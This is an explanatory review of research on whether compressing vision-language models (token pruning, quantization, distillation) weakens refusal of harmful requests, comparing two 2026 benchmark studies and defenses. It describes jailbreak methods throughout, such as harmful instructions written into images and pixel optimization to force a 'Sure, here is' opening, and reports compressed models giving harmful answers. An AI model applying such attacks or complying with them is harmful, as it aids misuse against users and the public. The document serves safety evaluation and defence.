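# Do efficiency techniques in multimodal models weaken safety behavior?

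## What the efficiency techniques change and how safety is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. A separate neural network, the image encoder, converts each image into a series of vectors called visual tokens, which the language model processes alongside the text tokens. These models answer questions about photographs, transcribe documents, interpret charts and operate software from screenshots.

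Images, video and audio make multimodal models expensive to run. In *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2025) write that these make up over 80% of the input tokens in most reasoning tasks. They estimate that a 90-minute video takes 54 million tokens, at ten frames a second and a thousand tokens a frame. Attention, the operation through which tokens exchange information, compares tokens in pairs, so doubling the tokens quadruples the comparisons. To reduce the cost, developers discard visual tokens, store the model's weights or intermediate results with fewer bits, skip part of the attention computation, or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

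Evaluations of efficiency techniques mostly test ordinary tasks. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, note that evaluations of compressed attention memory in text-only models have measured accuracy and perplexity (how well a model predicts text) but not safety. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, describe the same gap for methods that discard visual tokens. Refusing a dangerous request and answering a question about a chart are different behaviors, and compression may not degrade them at the same rate.

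### From photograph to reply

Suppose a user uploads a 1,024-by-768-pixel photograph of the bottles under a kitchen sink and asks which of them give off a poisonous gas when mixed. The text names no chemical, so both the correct answer and any judgment of how dangerous it would be depend on the image.

*ResVision* (2026) describes how Qwen3.8, a recent open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, first processes an image. A convolution cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a vector. Self-attention layers mix information between the patches, and a small network then merges every two-by-two block into one visual token. The photograph yields 64 × 48 = 3,072 patches, which become 768 visual tokens after merging. The number of tokens varies between models. For the older Qwen2.5-VL, which uses patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the formula in *VTCBench* (2025) gives about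 1,000 tokens for the same photograph. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3 divides an 896-by-896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 visual tokens.

So even the "uncompressed" model has condensed the image by a factor of four or more. This differs from later compression because the model is trained with it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a first stage that trains only the merging network, followed by stages that train the whole model on the merged tokens. Pruning usually happens after training and without retraining, which Shao and colleagues count among its main advantages. The language model may then receive sets of visual tokens unlike any it was trained on.

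Inside the language model, each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. Attention combines them as

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The product QKᵀ gives each pair of tokens a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores for one query and divides by their sum, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the values under those weights.

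A text token might attend to four visual tokens: one from a bottle, with a score of 2, and three from the cupboard wall, with a score of 1 each. The exponentials are 7.39 for the bottle and 2.72 for each wall token, so the bottle gets a weight of 0.48. If the bottle's value is 10 and each wall token's is 2, the output is 5.8. Deleting two of the wall tokens leaves the bottle's score at 2 but raises its weight to 0.73 and the output to 7.8. Deletion removes information and also shifts the deleted tokens' weight onto the remaining tokens.

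Visual token pruning does this deletion on a large scale. In Wang and colleagues' formulation, a scoring function rates the importance of each visual token in a given context, and pruning keeps the K tokens with the highest scores. At a pruning rate of 75%, the photograph keeps 192 of its 768 tokens. In text-guided pruning, the context is the user's wording, so a question about bottles favors the tokens that show the bottles. Vision-centric pruning uses the image alone, for example the attention that each patch receives inside the encoder, so it keeps the same tokens whatever the question.

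Query-based compression fits the word "pruning" badly. A few learned vectors gather information from all the visual tokens through attention, and the language model receives only those vectors. LLaVA-Mini, a model of this design, passes on a single visual token where the related LLaVA-1.5 uses 576. It takes training to make this work. (The "query" in the name is the learned vector. Shao and colleagues use the label more widely, for methods that match visual tokens to the user's prompt as well.)

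Where a method prunes visual tokens also matters. Pruning in the encoder keeps the discarded tokens out of the language model. FastV, an early and widely copied method, removes half of the visual tokens after the language model's second layer, so the other tokens could already have absorbed information from them in the first two layers.

The model then writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Serving software stores these in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. In an illustrative model with 32 layers, where each token's key and value in each layer contain 1,024 16-bit numbers apiece, one token takes 128 kilobytes and the photograph's 768 tokens take 96 megabytes. Cache quantization stores the same numbers with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the photograph's tokens take 24 megabytes plus a small overhead. Cache eviction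 deletes entries. H2O and SnapKV, two eviction methods from work on text-only models, use attention patterns to choose which entries to keep. If a method evicts only after the model has processed the whole prompt, the first token of the reply still comes from the complete cache, so eviction can affect the reply only from the second token onward.

Sparse attention skips the comparison of some pairs of tokens but still passes every token to the next layer, so Shao and colleagues do not classify it as token compression.

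All of these techniques are approximations, so the output would differ from the original model's even with perfect arithmetic. Other speed-ups are exact. FlashAttention, a widely used attention program, computes the same softmax formula in blocks that suit the graphics processor. Only the order of the additions changes, which can slightly alter the result because floating-point arithmetic rounds each sum. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. These differences occasionally change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the replies diverge from there. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated runs of the same model were not bit-identical, even though the most probable token was always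 picked. A compressed model can therefore differ from the original on a few prompts for reasons unrelated to compression.

Exact and approximate efficiency techniques sometimes conflict. Pruning inside the language model requires explicit attention scores, which FlashAttention does not expose, so the pruning code has to recompute some of them. For methods that prune at many layers, this extra work can cancel out the savings.

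### Rounding the weights

Every step so far multiplies vectors by the model's weights, several billion numbers that normally take 16 bits each. Weight quantization stores them in fewer bits by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values. A simple 4-bit version gives each group of weights one scale, equal to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7. It then divides every weight in the group by that scale and rounds the result to an integer from −7 to 7. At run time, the software multiplies the integers by the scale to get approximate weights.

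The table applies this to four weights, first alone and then in a group with a fifth weight of 3.5.

| Original weight | Integer, scale 0.1 | Restored value | Integer with the outlier, scale 0.5 | Restored value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0 |
| −0.31 | −3 | −0.3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.46 | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3.50 | (absent) | (absent) | 7 | 3.5 |

One large value makes the grid five times coarser for its neighbors, so the smallest weight rounds to zero and two clearly different weights round to the same number. Xu and colleagues describe this effect in the key-value cache of text-only models, where a few channels (positions within the key or value vectors) have far larger ranges than the rest. The usual remedy is to share each scale among fewer numbers, for instance 64 at a time, which requires storing more scales.

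Quantization methods also differ in how they choose the grid. *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs* (Kurz, Wieczorek et al., 2026) compares a data-free method, which looks only at the weights, with a data-aware one, which runs sample inputs through the vision-language model and protects the weights that matter most for them. The data-aware method used 128 samples from an image-caption dataset for calibration. Behavior that those samples don't cover, which could easily include refusing harmful requests, gets no special protection. The label "4-bit" therefore doesn't identify a single model, because each combination of method, settings and calibration data yields a different build, meaning one particular compressed copy. The natural comparison for each build is the full-precision (16-bit) original.

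### Training a smaller copy

Distillation produces new weights by training. A smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher, and the student then takes over the whole path from tokens to reply. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, use a standard form of the loss, with text-only models:

L = (1 − α) L_CE + α L_KD

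The cross-entropy term L_CE is low when the student assigns high probability to the reference answer in the dataset. The distillation term L_KD measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's. Budathoki and colleagues set α to 0.5.

Suppose that after a harmful request the teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7, "Sure" 0.2 and everything else 0.1, while the student gives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.10. If the reference answer begins with "Sorry", the cross-entropy is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and with equal weights the total loss is 0.40. The teacher's full distribution provides more information than the single reference token because it also includes the low probability of "Sure". But the loss includes this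 information only if the training data contain harmful requests. If the data are entirely benign, no term in the loss measures refusal, so the student's refusals can become more or less frequent without raising the loss.

A study's full-precision baseline may itself be a distilled model. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, for example, lists distillation from stronger teachers as one of three post-training phases.

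### Refusals, jailbreaks and false descriptions

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and it is tested with questions that sound dangerous but are not. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a harmful answer from a model that would refuse the plain request. With vision-language models, an attacker can also write the request into the picture as text, adjust pixels by optimization, or pair a vague question with a harmful scene. The attack success rate is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Some authors use the term only for prompts that include an attack. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) calls the same ratio the harmfulness rate when there is no attack.

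Refusal rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%. Out of 100 harmful prompts, a model might refuse 80, answer 12 harmfully and give useless responses to the other 8. If compression garbles 10 of the refusals, the refusal rate drops to 70% while the attack success rate stays at 12%. This is why *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) scored refusal by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and scored harmfulness separately with a classifier model. The rule or model that assigns such labels is called the judge, and judges sometimes mislabel responses.

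A refusal rate without an over-refusal rate is also hard to interpret. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, treat low attack success and low over-refusal as goals in tension, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect score on the first. Zhang and colleagues borrow a way to separate the two from signal detection theory. With H the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless ones refused and z the inverse of the normal distribution function, they compute

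d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless requests, and c is the threshold for refusing, with lower values meaning more refusals of both. Suppose the original model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, while a build refuses 95% and 30%. The refusal rate for harmful requests improves by 5 points, but d′ falls from 2.56 to 2.17 and c falls from 0 to −0.56. The build refuses more requests of both kinds and is worse at telling them apart.

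In image tasks, hallucination means stating something the image does not show, such as a bottle of bleach that is not in the cupboard. Benchmarks typically measure it with questions about objects or by checking descriptions against the image. Hallucination involves no harmful request or refusal, but a hallucinated label in the sink example could still hurt someone.

### Where refusal sits in the model

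Two 2024 findings from text-only models explain why researchers suspect that compression might weaken refusal more than other abilities. In the first, Qi and colleagues found that safety training in the Llama-2 and Gemma chat models of the time had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few output tokens. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. When the researchers forced the base version of Llama-2, which has had no safety training, to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Conversely, when they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models produced harmful content in more than half of cases, up from almost none. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which seldom includes replies that start to comply and then refuse. If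 refusal depends this heavily on the first few tokens, a small error introduced there by compression could change the rest of the reply.

That account still holds for much of current practice, with qualifications. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' alignment as shallow, and proposes a training design that moves the safety decision later. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training order strengthened the suppression of unsafe tokens 2.7-fold at positions 20 to 100 of the reply, so depth depends on training. Ri and colleagues tested four reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They found that a simple classifier could largely predict the eventual refusal from the model's internal state at the first thinking token, and that the signal rose sharply as the model finished processing the prompt. *Refusal Falls off a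 Cliff* (2025) reports that in some reasoning models the refusal signal instead drops abruptly at the end of the thinking section. Models may therefore be vulnerable at the end of the prompt or the end of the reasoning, as well as in the first words of the reply.

The other finding concerns activations, the vectors that a model computes for each token at each layer. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions, which gives a direction. In each of 13 chat models, they found one such direction that strongly influenced refusal. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it caused refusals of harmless ones. In the simplest picture, a model refuses when the activation's component along this direction exceeds some value, say 2. An approximation error that lowers a harmful request's component from 3 to 1.5 would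 then turn a refusal into compliance. An error of the same size along one of the thousands of other directions may not affect refusal, but average measures of error would barely distinguish the two.

Later work has qualified the finding that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two results from 2025. One is that whole families of directions can control refusal. The other is that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak may suppress refusal while the internal representation of harm persists. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted directions for 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, yet pushing activations along any of them raised refusal and over-refusal in nearly the same way. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared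 three training methods on the same base models and found that each produced a different internal structure for refusal. An error that is harmless in one model could therefore be damaging in another of the same size.

All four of those studies concern text-only models. For vision-language models, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, showed in three models that a refusal direction taken from text also works on image inputs. They also found that this direction overlaps with a component that any image produces, safe or unsafe. Zhang and colleagues found a related effect on behavior when they attached a blank white image to a written request. The refusal threshold clearly shifted in 17 of 22 model settings, upward in some and downward in others. In three of the five models they examined internally, the refusal signal had moved before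 the first word of the reply. Visual tokens can evidently influence refusal without depicting anything, so pruning could affect refusal even when it removes only tokens from blank parts of an image.

### Differential degradation

Suppose a full-precision model answers 70% of image questions correctly and has an attack success rate of 12%, while a compressed build has rates of 69% and 21%. A developer who tolerates an accuracy loss of up to 2 points would approve the compressed build because accuracy fell by only 1 point, even though attack success rose by 9. This is an example of differential degradation, in which a safety measure worsens by more than the capability measures used for approval.

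Comparing wrong answers with harmful ones by percentage points is crude. A rise in harmful answers from 12% to 21% is a relative increase of three quarters, and there is no set way to weigh a wrong answer against a harmful one. The measured difference also depends partly on chance. If the two tests are treated as independent samples, a 9-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 harmful prompts per model and about 1.6 points with 1,000. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the error further, and the difference in rates is then called the paired shift. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the paired shift. If 130 prompts out of 1,000 newly obtain a harmful answer and 40 no longer do, the paired shift is 9 points, but the changed-label rate, which counts changes in both directions, is 17%.

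With the same 2-point tolerance, the possible outcomes look like this.

| Outcome | Accuracy | Attack success | What an accuracy check shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 70% → 70% | 12% → 12% | No problem, correctly |
| Both fall | 70% → 62% | 12% → 21% | A problem, though not the safety loss itself |
| Only safety falls | 70% → 69% | 12% → 21% | No problem, wrongly |
| Safety improves | 70% → 69% | 12% → 6% | No problem, and no sign of the gain |

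An accuracy check catches a build that loses both accuracy and safety, but only because its accuracy fell. It misses a build that loses only safety. A lower attack success rate doesn't always mean that a build is safer, because the rate also drops when the build refuses too much or can no longer read the text that an attacker has hidden in the picture, and it would be zero for a build that produced only gibberish.

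## Benchmark comparisons: jailbreaks after visual token pruning

In 2026, two groups tested whether visual token pruning changes how easily a vision-language model can be jailbroken, and they reached opposite conclusions. Wang and colleagues found that most pruning methods raise attack success. In *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, Gu, Cui and colleagues found that pruning can make models refuse more often. The two sets of results conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Each group used three jailbreak benchmarks, two of which were the same, and on one of the shared benchmarks the established pruning methods mostly weakened resistance to jailbreaks in both studies.

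### Eight methods on one model

Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, on three sets of attacks. MM-SafetyBench pairs a vaguely worded request with an image that supplies the harmful subject. FigStep writes the harmful instruction into the picture and asks the model to fill in a numbered list. JailBreakV-28K combines text jailbreaks with images. The utility score below averages four ordinary benchmarks of visual question answering and conversation.

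| Method | What selects the tokens | Tokens removed | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 54.0% | 64.5 |
| Random | Chance | 75% | 52.7% | 63.0 |
| TRIM | User's text | 75% | 62.3% | 63.8 |
| FitPrune | User's text | 75% | 63.1% | 64.3 |
| SparseVLM | User's text | 75% | 62.7% | 61.8 |
| HiPrune | Image alone | 75% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
| PruMerge | Image alone | 75% | 61.9% | 61.1 |
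| FasterVLM | Image alone | 75% | 63.2% | 64.3 |
| LLaVA-MQT | Learned queries | 99.3% | 46.8% | 57.5 |
| LLaVA-Mini | Learned queries | 99.8% | 32.0% | 64.6 |

FasterVLM and FitPrune are clear cases of differential degradation. Each raised attack success by about 9 points but lowered utility by only 0.2, so both would have passed an accuracy check. PruMerge is a less clear case because its average utility fell by 3.4 points and its score on MM-Vet, one of the four utility benchmarks, fell from 36.2 to 29.6. A careful developer would probably notice that. Wang and colleagues identify text-guided pruning as the most harmful type, but average attack success for the three text-guided methods is only about one point higher than for the three image-only methods.

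Attack success rose most on benchmarks that put the harmful content in the image. For the five methods with a breakdown by benchmark, it rose by 6 to 13 points on MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, and by 2 to 8 points on JailBreakV-28K.

This experiment provides limited evidence about models in use, for two reasons. More than half of the attacks already worked on the unpruned model, so there was little safety behavior to lose. The bar for counting an attack as successful was also low. In one published example, which Wang and colleagues present as a jailbreak, the pruned model was given a picture of a weapon system and produced a generic outline of product development (research, design, prototyping, testing). The 9-point rise in attack success therefore doesn't mean that the model gave usable dangerous instructions 9 points more often.

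LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini, the two query-based models at the bottom of the table, were trained separately and are not compressed versions of the LLaVA-1.5 in the first row. Their lower attack success could therefore come from their extreme compression, their training data or their training procedure. Isolating the effect of compression would require training one model twice on the same data, with and without the query bottleneck.

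### The attention ratio

Wang and colleagues' explanation builds on the fact that the remaining tokens absorb the attention weight of deleted ones. Importance-based methods mostly delete background, so attention shifts toward the foreground, which in a jailbreak image is often the harmful part. They divide the visual tokens into a malicious set M and a background set B, which they call the safety buffer, and define

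S = Σ exp(q·k) over M, N = Σ exp(q·k) over B, ρ = S / (S + N)

Here q is the query of the attending token, k is the key of each visual token, and ρ is the malicious tokens' share of all attention to the image.

Suppose the malicious attention is S = 3 and the background attention is N = 7, so that ρ = 0.30. A method that removes 80% of the background attention and none of the malicious attention leaves N = 1.4, and ρ rises to 3/4.4 = 0.68. Random pruning removes equal shares of both on average, so with a quarter of each left, ρ is still 0.75/(0.75 + 1.75) = 0.30. On this account, only importance-based pruning should be harmful, which matches the table.

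The formula leaves out the text tokens, which compete for the same attention. Wang and colleagues say that including them would not change the conclusion, but it does change the result for random pruning. If the text tokens contribute 10 to the denominator, the malicious tokens start with 3/20 = 15% of all attention. Removing 80% of the background tokens raises that to 21%, while randomly pruning 75% of the visual tokens cuts it to 0.75/12.5 = 6%. So random pruning keeps the malicious tokens' share of *visual* attention constant but cuts their share of total attention by more than half.

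In the random-pruning test, attack success on MM-SafetyBench was 59.4% without pruning, 60.1% with half of the visual tokens removed, 55.6% with 80% removed, 52.2% with 90% removed and 34.9% with 99% removed. These results rule out the explanation that having fewer visual tokens is enough to make the model less safe. They don't show that background tokens protect the model, because random deletion also removes most of the patches that depict the harmful object or spell out the harmful words, and that alone could hold attack success down.

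In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the attention directly. In the model pruned with TRIM, they divided the image tokens' attention scores by a temperature τ before the softmax, where values above 1 flatten the distribution. They measured the flattening with the entropy −Σ α log α, where α is each visual token's share of the visual attention. As τ fell from 1.9 to its normal value of 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and attack success rose from 58% to 65%. Because this is an intervention, it's better evidence than a correlation across methods that attention affects attack success.

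The experiment does not separate safety from ability. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures, ranged from 60% to 69% over the same settings. Wang and colleagues call that relatively stable, but this 9-point range is wider than the 7-point range in attack success. TRIM's ordinary ScienceQA score is 69%, so the flattened settings must have lost accuracy. A model that makes worse use of images in general may also follow harmful images less well. Rescaling only the image scores also changes how much attention the image gets relative to the text, so the experiment altered two things at once.

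Their other two checks are weaker. In the first, removing the image foreground lowered attack success from 59.4% to 50.0%, and removing the background raised it to 65.9%. But the background-removal figures match those for TRIM to the second decimal, on both attack success and ScienceQA, so this may be the same run under another name. In the second, entropy was higher for the original model and random pruning (3.39 and 3.20) than for the six importance-based methods (2.21 to 2.79). Among those six, entropy predicts little about attack success, since FasterVLM had the highest attack success and one of the highest entropies.

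Together, these tests are good evidence that the choice of tokens matters more than their number. It is plausible that harmful content receives the attention that would have gone to the deleted background, but the experiments don't establish this.

### Higher refusal on two newer models

Gu and colleagues propose deleting visual tokens that fit poorly with the text representation, because safety training happens mostly in text and such tokens may disturb the model's behavior. The deletion happens at a chosen layer of the language model. They define the distance between a visual token and a text token as the negative of the attention weight from the text token to the visual token, averaged over attention heads. A visual token's overall distance is its distance to the nearest text token in the second half of the prompt's text tokens, and the farthest visual tokens are deleted first. For example,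 a visual token whose highest attention weight from those text tokens is 0.003 is deleted before one whose highest is 0.02.

Despite the different motivation, this amounts to deleting the visual tokens that the text attends to least. Text-guided pruning does much the same, as does FastV, which uses only the last token's attention. So the papers can't disagree simply because one group deletes "important" tokens and the other deletes "misaligned" ones.

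The tests covered LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen-2.5-VL-7B on three benchmarks: MM-SafetyBench, SafeBench (the FigStep data under another name), and HADES, which combines harmful words, a generated harmful picture and an adversarial image. The main measure counts refusals by matching phrases such as "I am sorry". The refusal rates for Qwen-2.5-VL are below. Higher is safer, the reverse of the previous table.

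| Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0% | 8.5% | 33.7% | 20.4% |
| FastV | 0.0% | 29.8% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| PDrop | 4.5% | 20.2% | 38.6% | 21.1% |
| VTW | 5.3% | 26.4% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| Average pooling | 16.3% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 19.8% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 31.5% | 30.0% | 39.5% | 33.7% |

The average column is misleading because opposite changes on individual benchmarks offset each other. FastV eliminated every detected refusal on SafeBench and more than tripled refusals on HADES, but the average moved only from 20.4% to 22.7%. PDrop and VTW show the same pattern to a lesser degree.

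Nearly all of the new method's lead over FastV in the table comes from SafeBench. Its lead is 0.2 points on HADES and 1.3 points on MM-SafetyBench.

Gu and colleagues also used GPT-5 mini to measure how often the model declined or redirected the conversation. By that measure, the unpruned Qwen-2.5-VL handled 60.8% of HADES prompts safely, compared with 8.5% by keyword matching, and FastV raised the 60.8% to 72.6%. This is a gain of 12 points, compared with 21 by keyword matching, and part of the keyword gain is probably a change from polite deflection to explicit apology. On SafeBench the two measures agree, and the share of replies GPT-5 mini scored as safe fell from 20.3% to 3.5%.

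Pruning the farthest tokens improved refusal, pruning the nearest sharply reduced it, and pruning a random set had an effect in between. The choice of tokens therefore matters, but it is unclear whether the drop from pruning the nearest ones reflects less safe behavior. On SafeBench, the harmful request appears only as text in the image, and the nearest tokens plausibly include that text. A model that can't read the request may invent a harmless list instead of refusing. The GPT-5 mini scale scores replies that miss the request separately, but the published rate counts only refusals, so these replies lower it as much as harmful answers do.

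One of their examples suggests that the improvement isn't only due to the model failing to see the harmful content. The image contains a written request for steps to create counterfeit certificates. With 25% of the visual tokens removed, the model listed the steps. With 75% removed, including many of the tokens over the harmful text, it refused and mentioned counterfeit certificates. Information from the image must have reached the text tokens before the pruning layer, which is a reason to expect the choice of layer to matter.

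Moving FastV's pruning from its usual early layer to layers 13 to 17 raised its SafeBench refusal rate from 0% to 29.5%, close to the 32.5% that Gu and colleagues' rule reached in the same comparison. Most of the gap between the two methods on SafeBench therefore comes from the choice of layer, not the distance measure.

For each benchmark, Gu and colleagues tried all 28 layers of Qwen-2.5-VL with three pruning ratios, 84 settings in all, and kept the setting that did best on validation data. This selected layer 13 for SafeBench, layer 2 for HADES and layer 11 for MM-SafetyBench. They left the competing methods at their original settings. On SafeBench, the gain shrank from 17 points on the validation data to 12.5 on the test data, as one would expect after picking the best of 84 settings.

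Results from a fixed layer are a fairer guide to deployment, since a developer doesn't know which attack will arrive. With layer 14 throughout, Qwen-2.5-VL refused 30.5% of prompts on SafeBench, almost as many as with the tuned layer, but only 35.6% on MM-SafetyBench, 2 points more than the unpruned model. LLaVA-OneVision's refusal rate similarly rose by 10 points on SafeBench and 2 on MM-SafetyBench. There is no fixed-layer result for HADES, where the effective layers were 1 to 12.

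Gu and colleagues describe using 30% of the data for validation and 70% for testing, which would leave 350 of SafeBench's 500 prompts for testing. But every SafeBench percentage for LLaVA-OneVision is a multiple of 0.2, which fits a test set of 500 prompts, not 350. The test set may therefore include the prompts used for tuning. The Qwen-2.5-VL percentages fit a test set of 400 prompts.

The paper's strongest evidence of real protection comes from a different experiment, which measured attack success directly. An attacker with full access to Qwen-2.5-VL optimized the pixels of an image to make the model begin its response with "Sure, here is". Depending on how much the image could change, this worked 58% to 66% of the time on the unpruned model and 4% to 14% on the pruned one. When the attacker knew the pruning rule and optimized against it, success rose to between 12% and 32%, still well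 below the rate on the unpruned model.

Pruning made the model worse at reading text. On OCRBench, a text-recognition benchmark, the score fell from 861 to 753 at 75% pruning. At 25% pruning, the score was 855 and SafeBench refusal was 25.5%, so a developer could get about half of the safety gain with little loss in text recognition. Gu and colleagues also report mixed effects on hallucination.

### Where the studies agree

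Both groups found that established pruning methods tended to weaken safety on the FigStep data. Wang and colleagues measured increases of 6 to 11 points in attack success. In Gu and colleagues' tests, all four established methods lowered the refusal rate on Qwen-2.5-VL. On LLaVA-OneVision, PDrop lowered it from 16.4% to zero and VTW lowered it to 7.4%, but FastV and average pooling raised it by 2 and 5 points.

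Wang and colleagues and Gu and colleagues report conflicting results on MM-SafetyBench. Wang and colleagues found that attack success rose under all five pruning methods for which they give a breakdown. In Gu and colleagues' tests, refusal rates rose under every method on both models, by as much as 11 points.

These results don't strictly contradict each other, because refusals and successful attacks can increase together. For example, a model might refuse 30 of 100 requests, answer 40 harmlessly and answer 30 harmfully before pruning, then refuse 35, answer 25 harmlessly and answer 40 harmfully afterward. Wang and colleagues' judge for MM-SafetyBench sorted replies into safe, unsafe and refusal, but their results give only the share of successful attacks, so readers can't check whether this happened.

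The more likely explanation is that the experiments differ in nearly everything else. The groups used different models and had no established pruning method in common. Several of Wang and colleagues' methods select tokens before the language model sees them, while Gu and colleagues' rule works inside it. The groups also used different measures, which alone can produce large gaps. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ordinary LLaVA-1.5 resisted 64.8% of MM-SafetyBench attacks, which implies an attack success rate of about 35%. Wang and colleagues report 59% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same benchmark. This 24-point gap is about twice the largest effect of pruning in Wang and colleagues' study.

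An experiment to settle the question would need few resources by current standards. It would test both sets of methods on both models, at fixed layers, and report the full split between refusals, harmless answers and harmful ones. It would help to include matched inputs like those in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), whose 420 test cases include some that change only the wording and others that change only the image. The experiment should also measure over-refusal, which neither group reports.

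The evidence so far best supports the view that off-the-shelf pruning often weakens resistance to harmful text in images. The claim that pruning improves robustness holds for one method at well-chosen layers, but Gu and colleagues' own table shows that it doesn't hold for pruning in general. Neither group tested a strongly aligned model. Qwen-2.5-VL refused only a fifth of the attacks before pruning, judging by keyword matching.

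### Repairing the pruned model

Wang and colleagues propose a fix called safety-aware pruning, which runs on top of an existing pruning method and needs no training. It first scores the tokens that survived pruning to find suspicious ones. A token's score is the average attention it receives from the user's text, multiplied by one minus its cosine similarity to a "safe" vector. That vector comes from the model's internal state on the instruction "Please answer this question safely and accurately". The ten highest-scoring tokens become "malicious anchors".

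Next, the procedure restores some background tokens. With 75% pruning, LLaVA-1.5 keeps 144 visual tokens. The procedure replaces about 14 of the least important ones with the same number drawn at random from the discarded tokens. Finally, it cuts the attention weight of each anchor by 60% and spreads the removed weight evenly over the restored tokens. In the earlier example, if the anchors cover all of the malicious content, ρ falls from 0.68 to 0.27, slightly below its value before pruning.

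The defense reduced average attack success from 62.3% to 50.2% with TRIM and from 63.2% to 47.6% with FasterVLM, both below the unpruned model's 54.0%. Average utility changed by at most about 1.4 points. With the defense and TRIM, a reply step took 57 milliseconds, compared with 56 for TRIM alone and 94 for the unpruned model, so nearly all of the speed gain from pruning remained. An external safety filter called LLaVAGuard gave similar protection but took 160 milliseconds.

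Restoring background tokens without changing the attention weights lowered attack success by only 2 points on MM-SafetyBench and 3 on FigStep, while cutting the anchors' attention without restoring tokens lowered it by about 12 points on each. If missing background were the main problem, restoring some of it should have helped more, although a 10% swap is a mild test. The repair looks more like a general method for suppressing suspicious image content, and it might work just as well on an unpruned model.

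The abstract's claim that attack success falls by "up to 62%" refers to a variant that also reweights the user's text. On MM-SafetyBench, this variant lowered FasterVLM's attack success rate from 72.0% to 10.3%, a drop of 62 percentage points, while the image-only version lowered it to 54.6%. Wang and colleagues don't report utility scores for the text variant, and a method that plays down parts of the user's instruction could easily harm ordinary answers. They also leave testing against attackers who know about the repair to future work.

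*SafePTR* (2025) instead uses token deletion as a defense. In a few early and middle layers, it removes the visual and text tokens that differ most from a safety instruction, then restores harmless features in later layers. Like Gu and colleagues' results, this is consistent with the idea that deleting tokens can help or hurt safety depending on which ones are removed.

### Discretized image features as a defense

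Zhao and colleagues' system, Q-MLLM, keeps all 576 visual tokens but compresses the information in them by replacing each token with the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 16,000 vectors. This technique, vector quantization, is unrelated to weight quantization. It makes image input more like text, which also comes from a fixed vocabulary.

Q-MLLM's codebook is meant to block attacks that adjust pixels little by little. In an ordinary model, a tiny change to the image produces a tiny change in the visual tokens, so an attacker can follow the gradient toward a harmful reply. With a codebook, a small change usually leaves every token at the same entry, so it has no effect. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the attacker's loss on LLaVA-1.5 kept falling over 500 steps, while on Q-MLLM it stopped improving after about 250 and stayed too high for the attack to work.

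In Zhao and colleagues' jailbreak tests, Q-MLLM-7B resisted 98.4% of attacks on average, compared with 49.5% for LLaVA-1.5. For one type of pixel attack, it resisted 100%. They acknowledge that they didn't test random-search attacks, which need no gradient and are the natural next thing for an attacker to try.

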